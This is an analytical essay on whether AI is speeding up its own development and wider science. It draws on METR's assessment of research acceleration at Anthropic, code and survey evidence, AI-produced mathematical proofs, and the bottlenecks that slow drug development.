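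Over fifty years, however, growth of 2.5 times a year would multiply computing power by about 10²⁰. The world's power plants produce about 3,200 gigawatts on average, some 300 times what AI chips used in early 2026. If AI chips used all of that power and became 200 times as efficient, computing power could grow about 63,000-fold, which would take only 12 years at 2.5 times a year.

More generous assumptions don't add much time. If each calculation used no more energy than Landauer's minimum for one bit, growth could continue for 27 years. If AI could also use all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, around 170 million gigawatts, growth could continue for 39 years. Computing power therefore can't keep growing at its present pace for 50 years unless reversible computers or energy from space become practical on an enormous scale.

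Physics does allow slower exponential growth for that long. At 20% a year, computing power would grow about 9,000-fold in fifty years, well within the 63,000-fold limit. Better software could let that computing power achieve a million times as much, or more.

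## Has AI sped up research at the companies that build it?

If AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, the first signs should appear inside the companies that build it, because their researchers use new models before anyone else. These companies keep most of their records secret, but in 2026 Anthropic let outsiders study some of its own.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, a small METR team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, studied Anthropic by interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

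METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate relies on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which also covers models that the company has not released. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

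Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the present acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, these figures mean that without the added help from AI, progress would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

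Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and METR was allowed to disclose that it had. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Even the full evidence might not settle the matter because, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure about it. The forum commenter dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. One researcher favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

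Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's, though its public wording was more cautious. In its public report in August, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

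The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that the company has already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which reviewed Anthropic's August document separately, but she did not work on that review or see the redacted parts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

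### One bend or a curve?

A self-sustaining feedback loop would make the pace keep rising. METR's main figure compares the average pace before and after October 2025, so it cannot show whether the pace rose once or is still rising.

The AECI now rises by about 29 points a year, by dprkay's reading of METR's graph. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15. The AECI would gain 29 points in twelve months if the pace jumped to 29 in October 2025 and stayed there, or if it rose steadily from 15 to 43 through the year.

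| Months since October 2025 | Points gained if the pace jumped to 29 a year | Points gained if the pace keeps rising steadily from 15 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 |
| 9 | 22 | 19 |
| 12 | 29 | 29 |
| 24 | 58 | 86 |

During the first year, the two histories never differ by more than 3.5 points, while Epoch AI can place Gemini 3 Pro only between 151.5 and 158.4 on the public index, a range of almost seven points. A handful of models and one year of data are therefore not enough to tell a bend from a curve. A second year would separate them clearly, provided the tests still work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

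The result also depends on how one treats Mythos, the family that replaced Opus as Anthropic's largest models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that scores jumped once, at Mythos, and that the pace of progress was the same before and after. The newer unreleased models don't fit this account, because they score higher than the jump and the old pace would predict. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

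But the data could contain both a jump and a steeper slope. When dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph without the smaller Sonnet models, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted well. In another version, the slope steepens to 1.69 times the old one ten weeks after the first Mythos model, since researchers need time to learn to use a new model and to train its successor. Without the Mythos models, the other models have recently improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos models. This can't last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. They may be catching up by learning from Mythos.

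A large jump is difficult to reconcile with METR's finding about training compute. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have used about as much computing power as the trend from Opus 4.5 and 4.6 predicted, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used substantially less. Part of the gap between Mythos and those two models would then come from their smaller training runs. dprkay tentatively concludes that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled the old pace. Several straight lines, each steeper than the last, would amount to an accelerating curve. But dprkay allows that the pattern may be noise that happens to match what people expected.

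### Did Anthropic arrive late?

Another possible explanation, which involves no feedback loop, is that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training as OpenAI, but later. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests this on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments begun in 2024. The industry's best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast when reasoning models appeared in 2024. Almost all of that change came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed no speed-up at the time. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount a year later. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two, and the industry's leading models are not improving four times as fast as before 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with the earlier speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

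METR's figure for all developers partly supports this view. If Anthropic had only caught up, the pace across all companies should have changed little after October 2025, and 1.4 is well below 1.9. But 1.4 is also above 1, and METR's comparison period already included a year of reasoning models. Anthropic took the lead with a somewhat steeper slope than OpenAI's, which might explain part of the remaining increase. A second break in the trend at either company would be much harder to explain as late adoption.

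Epoch AI formally tested for acceleration in April 2026, when there was little data after Anthropic's break. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process. This method favours curves that forecast well over those that only fit past data.

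On every measure except WeirdML, the best forecasts came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to other models. The line for reasoning models starts with a jump and then rises roughly two to three times as fast. This looks like a single change of slope, but some curves that keep accelerating forecast almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

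On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best, with no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated their training on such conditions. The series also includes only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so the test could have missed a break in the trend. The other measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR's assessment has the same limitation, since the AECI covers well-specified tasks. Progress on open-ended research could have sped up less.

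### Eight times the code

Evidence that AI caused the acceleration has to come partly from how researchers use it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) worked out in July what the eightfold figure implies. Suppose that researchers spent half their time on code before AI. In the simplest model,

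research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If code grows eightfold and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of the square root of 8, about 2.8. Research also requires choosing questions, interpreting results and discussing them with colleagues, and the model includes no AI speedup for these tasks.

Kwa's estimate of the gain in research output stays between 2.75 and 2.9 whether other work can replace code more or less easily than this. If other work is a poor replacement, people spend the time saved on coding on everything else, so coding must have become about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good replacement, people spend more time coding, so coding need only have become about five times as fast.

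The true gain could be smaller for several reasons. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers using AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines of code per finished piece of work. AI also helps most with the code that matters least, such as code to draw a diagram of a project's tasks that nobody would have drawn by hand. Accounting for AI's smaller benefit on important code lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, and also accounting for longer code lowers it to about 2. His best guess is 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

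Researchers who work faster still have to share the company's chips, which limits how much research speeds up. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of research grows with labour to the power of 0.55 and with computing power to the power of 0.45. If computing power stays the same, researchers who get 2.83 times as much done speed up research 1.77 times. To double the speed, they would have to get 3.5 times as much done. This may explain why Anthropic said in April that AI had left it "well short" of doubling its research speed, even though its engineers were producing so much more code.

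The code count has since become much less informative. Infobae (October 2026), in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, reported from a securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Under Kwa's simplest model, a 45-fold increase in code implies a 6.7-fold gain, but the assumptions that gave 2.75 and 2.9 for an eightfold increase now give 3.7 and 12. Kwa notes that the close agreement at eightfold was a coincidence of the mathematics.

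Other internal figures also don't directly measure the speed of research. Tom's Hardware reports an Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But the task has a clear score, and a company whose training code is already well tuned has far less to gain. Anthropic estimated in September, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. If that work took no human time and the other 74% took as long as before, people would finish everything only 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

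### What researchers believe about their own speed

In a March 2026 survey, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that AI made them four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains what this would mean if taken literally. AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings. Redwood considers that very unlikely.

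People asked how much AI helps them may report how much faster they complete tasks rather than how much more useful work they produce, which is what matters. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked about both. The median respondent said the same tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. Median estimates of the increase in useful work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The two measures differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week, but would never have spent a week on it.

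The respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 for March 2027. They therefore expected growth to slow from about 50% in the first year to 25% in the second. Their answers are some evidence of how large the gains felt in early 2026, but they are a poor forecast because most respondents worked outside the leading companies and had not used those companies' unreleased models.

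METR's own employees gave lower answers than any other group it studied, perhaps because they knew how badly people judge their own speed. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools (METR, 2026) and thinks AI now probably speeds programmers up. But the new data are very weak, because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

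METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 records of seven METR staff members' work with Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These estimates cover only tasks for which people chose to use Claude Code, so they can't show how much faster a whole project went.

Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in a February risk report. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommends asking managers about the people they supervise, because managers may judge the value of the work better than the people who do it.

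### How much help would double progress?

Cotra works backward from METR's twofold acceleration to estimate how much help researchers must be getting. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If the two contribute equally and only algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress has to triple for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

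By the same steps, a fourfold gain in labour would make algorithmic progress only twice as fast, because two is the square root of four. If algorithms account for half of all improvement, models would improve only 1.5 times as fast.

Cotra then accounts for research getting harder. Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, while hiring continues at roughly its old pace, so the help from AI must keep growing to maintain the new speed. She guesses, with a wide margin of error, that after several months AI would have to make each researcher about ten times faster, as if they had ten days for every day that passed outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less because of the duplication penalty. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12-fold from internal models.

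Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter and Cotra's estimate of ten for October can both be right only if AI became several times as useful within a few months. The rise in code output and the staff's reports suggest that it did, but evidence of both kinds tends to overstate the gains. If it did not, either AI explains less of the acceleration than METR believes, or extra labour achieves more than Cotra assumes.

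Cotra's reasoning also implies that if Anthropic's scores keep rising in a straight line at twice the old slope, that would be evidence that AI's contribution is still increasing. When each discovery makes the next one harder, a single jump in research effort speeds up progress only for a while, so keeping the steeper slope would require research effort to grow faster than it used to. The steeper slope would not show that the loop could sustain itself without new chips and staff.

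### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind also has AI write most of its production code, but it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

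In late November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International (November 2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Progress may have sped up in the meantime, or AI may only be keeping it from slowing. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measured index, but it describes an earlier period. It also shows that a company can automate most of its coding without a visible change in how fast its models improve.

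OpenAI has published more about the inputs to its research than about the results. The share of its research compute used by coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, doubling about every four weeks. That growth can't continue for long, because the share can't exceed 100%. If the agents now use 5% of research compute, for example, their share can grow only another 20-fold.

Money may run short sooner. From OpenAI's figures, dprkay estimates that a researcher at the 90th percentile was spending $7,500 a day on tokens by 15 August, twice as much as on 10 July. If those are list prices and the real cost is a tenth as much, OpenAI can afford only a few more doublings unless it finds cheaper ways to run its agents. More importantly, nostalgebraist sees only one acceleration in OpenAI's scores, in 2024, before its agents became useful. So far, OpenAI's use of AI has risen hugely without a second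 acceleration, though the benefits may not have reached its released models yet.

### Earlier automation or runaway progress?

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's assessment strongly supports the conclusion that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and moderately supports the conclusion that progress will keep accelerating after that. He reaches this view by dividing the feedback loop into three stages.

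In the first stage, better models supply more research labour. Davidson now believes this link is much stronger than he had thought, because research labour seems to have grown a great deal while ECI scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress.

In the second stage, more labour adds to total research effort, unless experiments hold it back. The pace of progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. But a twofold speed-up is too small to test the more moderate view that computing power caps the pace at several times today's. It also doesn't test whether some algorithms work only in ever larger training runs, since Anthropic's runs kept growing. METR saw no serious bottlenecks ahead, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones. Davidson therefore changed his mind only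 slightly about this stage.

In the third stage, more research effort produces better models. METR thinks factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If so, improvements may have been easier to find than people assumed. Davidson considers this stage a little stronger than before. Someone who doubts that AI helped researchers much should raise their estimate of its strength by more, unless faster growth in hiring or experiment compute explains the acceleration. Two of the researchers METR quotes did point to hiring.

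Davidson may be too optimistic about the first stage. If AI's help grew from nothing to tenfold in the year after October 2025, while the AECI rose by 29 points, each point added about 8% more labour. If points on the AECI and the ECI are worth about the same, this is close to the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimated from earlier models, and below the 15% they think self-sustaining acceleration requires. Researchers would be getting far more help because the models improved so quickly, while each point of improvement added no more than before. Davidson says the evidence "could still go either way", and he expects full automation to make progress much faster even if progress does not keep accelerating.

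## Is science outside AI speeding up?

Discoveries outside the AI companies are usually public, so anyone can count them. In August 2026 METR gathered public records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and optimisation and checked whether any of them had begun to rise faster. It treated January 2026 as the date when AI's effects might first show. METR counted discoveries by people as well as by AI, because AI can help people discover more without being credited. AI agents collected and analysed the data. METR checked their work but warns that some mistakes probably remain.

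### Bugs, theorems and chess programs

The sharpest acceleration was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break into a system. The last column of the table shows projections for all of 2026 if the rate in the first part of the year continues.

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
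| OpenSSL (encrypts data) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's flaw reports mention AI, so it's unclear how much of the increase in reported flaws AI caused. Serious flaws also increased less than minor ones. According to the security firm VulnCheck, the number of newly reported vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have used rose only 10%. Attackers may take months or years to use a new flaw, so that gap could still close.

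In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. The number of combinatorics papers posted each month on arXiv, a public archive, nearly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July, but papers differ greatly in value. Lists of famous problems avoid this difficulty, but mathematicians solve those problems too rarely for a trend to be visible. For example, they had solved just under two a year from a list of 100 by the mathematician Ben Green. In 2026, AI helped settle one more problem from that list and half of another.

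METR saw no clear acceleration in seven records of people's attempts to do a fixed task faster or better. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. Gurobi, a program that finds the best plan within given limits, became 13% faster in its 2022 release but only 0.6% faster in 2025. The best proven limit on how quickly the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size has barely fallen since 2010, and people proved every improvement. AI systems set some records in the nanoGPT speedrun and in a similar contest to train an image classifier, but the gains were not unusually large.

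METR offers several possible explanations for the difference. People may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities, and Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in free use of one of its models to find and fix them. AI may be better at some kinds of discovery than at others. Companies may keep discoveries secret, especially those that make AI cheaper to train. Some records may be too poor to show a real acceleration.

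Secrecy could explain the nanoGPT record, but people have little reason to hide a better chess program. The ease of checking results can't explain the whole pattern either, since a computer can score a chess program at least as easily as it can confirm a security flaw. The optimisation records may have stayed flat because people had already tried most of the easy improvements, as in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model. But experts had also inspected OpenSSL closely for years, and AI still found many new flaws in it, so higher spending probably explains at least part of the difference.

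### Mathematics after August

METR's conclusions about mathematics were soon out of date. In 2025, mathematicians had tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and it slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). By 21 September 2026, an OpenAI model that had begun training on 28 August had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the motion of fluids, and more than 100 other long-standing problems, as OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

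On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions cover about 6% of the 4,000. About 42% of the 372 came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

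Most results came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent $400,000 to $4 million on all 4,000 problems, or about $1,000 to $11,000 for each one it solved or advanced.

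Theoretical computer science changed just as quickly. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI released a machine-checked proof on 26 October that the hypothesis is false, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can answer certain kinds of question. Its research system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider (November 2026) in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

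The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was proved in stages. It states that certain zeros of a function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, all lie on a single line. According to Anthropic, an unreleased version of Claude raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2% in August. OpenAI's October release included a proof that none lies beyond a certain distance from the line, which means that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It reduces the maximum difference to roughly the square root of *x*. For primes below 10¹⁶, that is about a hundred million instead of a hundred trillion.

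Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent programs had checked it. According to a Quanta article summarised in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), the proof took months of repeated work with an expert's guidance, unlike most of OpenAI's October results.

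### A backlog or a new pace?

In the 26 years after the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the seven Millennium Prize problems, mathematicians solved one. AI then helped solve two in three months. But this faster pace could end once AI runs out of problems it can help solve.

OpenAI's 4,000 problems had accumulated over decades, and the model went through them in weeks. It would probably solve far fewer if it tried the remaining 3,600 again. Suppose mathematicians pose 500 new problems a year (an invented number) and the same model can solve or advance 9% of them. Once it has cleared the backlog, it would make progress on 45 problems a year, compared with 372 in one release. A better model would bring another burst. The total would keep growing exponentially only if these bursts became larger or more frequent and someone supplied enough new problems.

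Discoveries can supply some of those problems. Many proofs that a computing task is hard had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its refutation reopened questions that researchers had treated as settled. New results can also make the next ones easier. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem (whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions) depends on two other results from the same release. Four other papers in the release cite the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine reports that techniques related to an AI result from before August helped solve other important problems within days. These are only a few cases, but in each a discovery quickly made others possible, which a lasting rise would require.

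Companies also duplicate each other's work, which wastes some of the added research effort. An internal Claude model found the core of its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI released one. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and a colleague at New York University also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

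People may also need to understand a proof before they can build on it. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) argues that something nobody can understand should not count as a proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes a milder complaint from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett also cites Terence Tao's proposal that mathematicians give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining it.

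The time people need to understand AI-written proofs varies greatly. Experts had worked through the 199-page partial result within two weeks of its release, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The full proof will take much longer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a 265-page guide written with the help of three companies' AI tools two days after the announcement. The guide still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove in readable form. If further progress has to wait for human readers, producing more proofs mainly adds to the backlog of unread ones. That backlog would slow discovery much less if AI can build directly on proofs that no person has read, as it seems to have done within OpenAI's release.

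Little of this mathematics has improved technology so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results. One of them is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which engineers use to process sound and images, but it improves on the old method by far too little to be worth using. Still, Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians would find practical uses for some of the ideas once they understood them. Until then, the results don't make the next AI model a better researcher, so they don't strengthen the feedback loop.

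Researchers could distinguish a temporary burst of solved problems from a lasting rise by tracking only problems posed after a certain date. If AI solves a growing share of these within a year of being posed, the increase can't come from clearing a backlog of older problems.

### More papers about AI

The record of science as a whole shows much less change. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined 20 years of data on arXiv papers, including the full text of about 70,000. The number of papers on AI had more than quadrupled in recent years, but in most other fields it had risen only slightly faster than before, if at all.

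After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, authors who had been posting papers since before 2020 had their names on more papers, mostly because each paper had more authors. When Brand split the credit for each paper equally among its authors, the output of these long-standing authors was roughly flat. Papers did not contain more theorems, figures or tables either.

To test whether researchers were using AI to check their work, Brand then had GPT-5.4 review 4,800 proofs. The model misses some errors, but the kinds that such models can catch should have become rarer if researchers had run their proofs past a good model before posting them. The error rate in 2025 was, if anything, higher than before, and some of the mistakes were simple algebra. Brand suspects that many researchers were not yet using AI to check proofs.

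He also suggests that scientists are used to developing a few good ideas a year, that they have limited time to understand what AI produces, and that the best models cost too much to run at the scale research needs. Experimental scientists also have to test their ideas in the physical world. His analysis dates from June 2026, so it doesn't include the autumn's results. Counts of papers and theorems can't show whether the average result became more valuable. Brand also used an AI model to judge this and found no improvement, but he doesn't trust AI judges on the question.

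### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case that AI will transform an experimental science. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that biology could progress as much in 5 to 10 years with AI as it would in 50 to 100 years with human biologists alone. He was writing about a future AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields, runs in millions of copies and can both analyse data and direct laboratory work.

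Amodei argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. A small group of exceptional scientists makes a large share of these discoveries, often long after they became possible. Biologists knew of the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If the delays come from a lack of insight rather than equipment, many more brilliant researchers could make such discoveries perhaps ten times as often.

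Amodei also names limits on how much AI can speed up research. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some questions need data that nobody has collected, and some systems are too complex to predict. Laws and human habits slow research, and intelligence can't break the laws of physics. He expects these limits to slow research a lot at first and then, except for the laws of physics, to matter less as AI finds ways around them.

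A constant tenfold speed-up would make progress in biology faster but not exponential. The pace would keep rising only if something else drove it, such as biological discoveries that improve AI or pay for more of it.

### Thirteen years for one drug

Human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide, so an experiment that follows ten divisions takes about ten days. The standard test of whether a drug causes cancer in rats or mice lasts two years. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010) estimates how long companies spend on each stage of developing a drug. The last column of the table shows what would happen if AI could choose and refine the molecule instantly but changed nothing else.

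| Stage | Typical time | With instant design |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 years | 0 |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 year | 1 year |
| Clinical trials | 6.5 years | 6.5 years |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Total | 13.5 years | 9 years |

Perfect design would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. To speed it up tenfold, a company would have to finish everything, including the trials, in 16 months.

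Even if each drug took as long to develop as it does now, however, more drugs could be approved each year. If ten times as many entered trials every year, about ten times as many would eventually be approved, although this would require far more patients, doctors and money. The delay matters most when one discovery depends on the result of another. At today's speed, the ten years of Amodei's compressed century allow only one full round of trials, so researchers could not use the results to design and test a second generation of drugs in that time.

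AI could also increase the number of approved drugs by reducing how many candidates fail in trials. Paul and colleagues' figures suggest that only about 12% of drugs that enter clinical trials reach the market. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the industry average. About 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and this is close to average. If those rates held and nothing else changed, about 22% of drugs that enter trials would reach the market, nearly twice as many as before. But only a handful of AI-discovered drugs had completed the second phase, so the 40% is very uncertain.

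Human trials of rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs, have taken longer than its discovery. The company Insilico used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule, and took about 18 months to select a candidate for further development. The first two rounds of human trials then took about three years. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* that patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The trial had only 71 patients, so a larger one still had to confirm the benefit.

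Automated laboratories speed up the part of research that comes before trials. In *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI describes how its model designed experiments for a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. In only six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, and the best reduced the cost by 40%. Robots greatly increased the number of experiments in each round, but the proteins still had to form before the model could plan the next round.

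Robots can also produce results faster than people can judge them. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Outside chemists then re-examined the data and argued that none of the materials was new. The laboratory's software had misidentified some of the samples.

### The arithmetic of the slowest step

The same calculation applies to any process with steps that AI can't speed up. If *f* is the share of the time taken by those steps and AI makes everything else *s* times as fast, then

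overall speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

Suppose a fifth of the work stays at its old speed, so *f* is 0.2. Making the rest 10 times as fast speeds up the whole 3.6 times, and making it 100 times as fast speeds up the whole 4.8 times. The whole can never speed up more than fivefold, the same limit as for the copies that shared a 100-day project. Amodei's tenfold speed-up requires that no more than a tenth of the work stay at its old speed.

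The economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He compares production to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link, so making one link much stronger helps little if the others stay the same. This corresponds to a ρ below 0 in the formula for combining thinking and computing power. The arithmetic above is the case where ρ is −1.

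Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this idea to forecast growth. In their model, machines gradually take over tasks in research and ordinary production, and growth accelerates. But output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060, because the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. They based the model on how automation affected the economy in the past. If AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did, the acceleration will come sooner.

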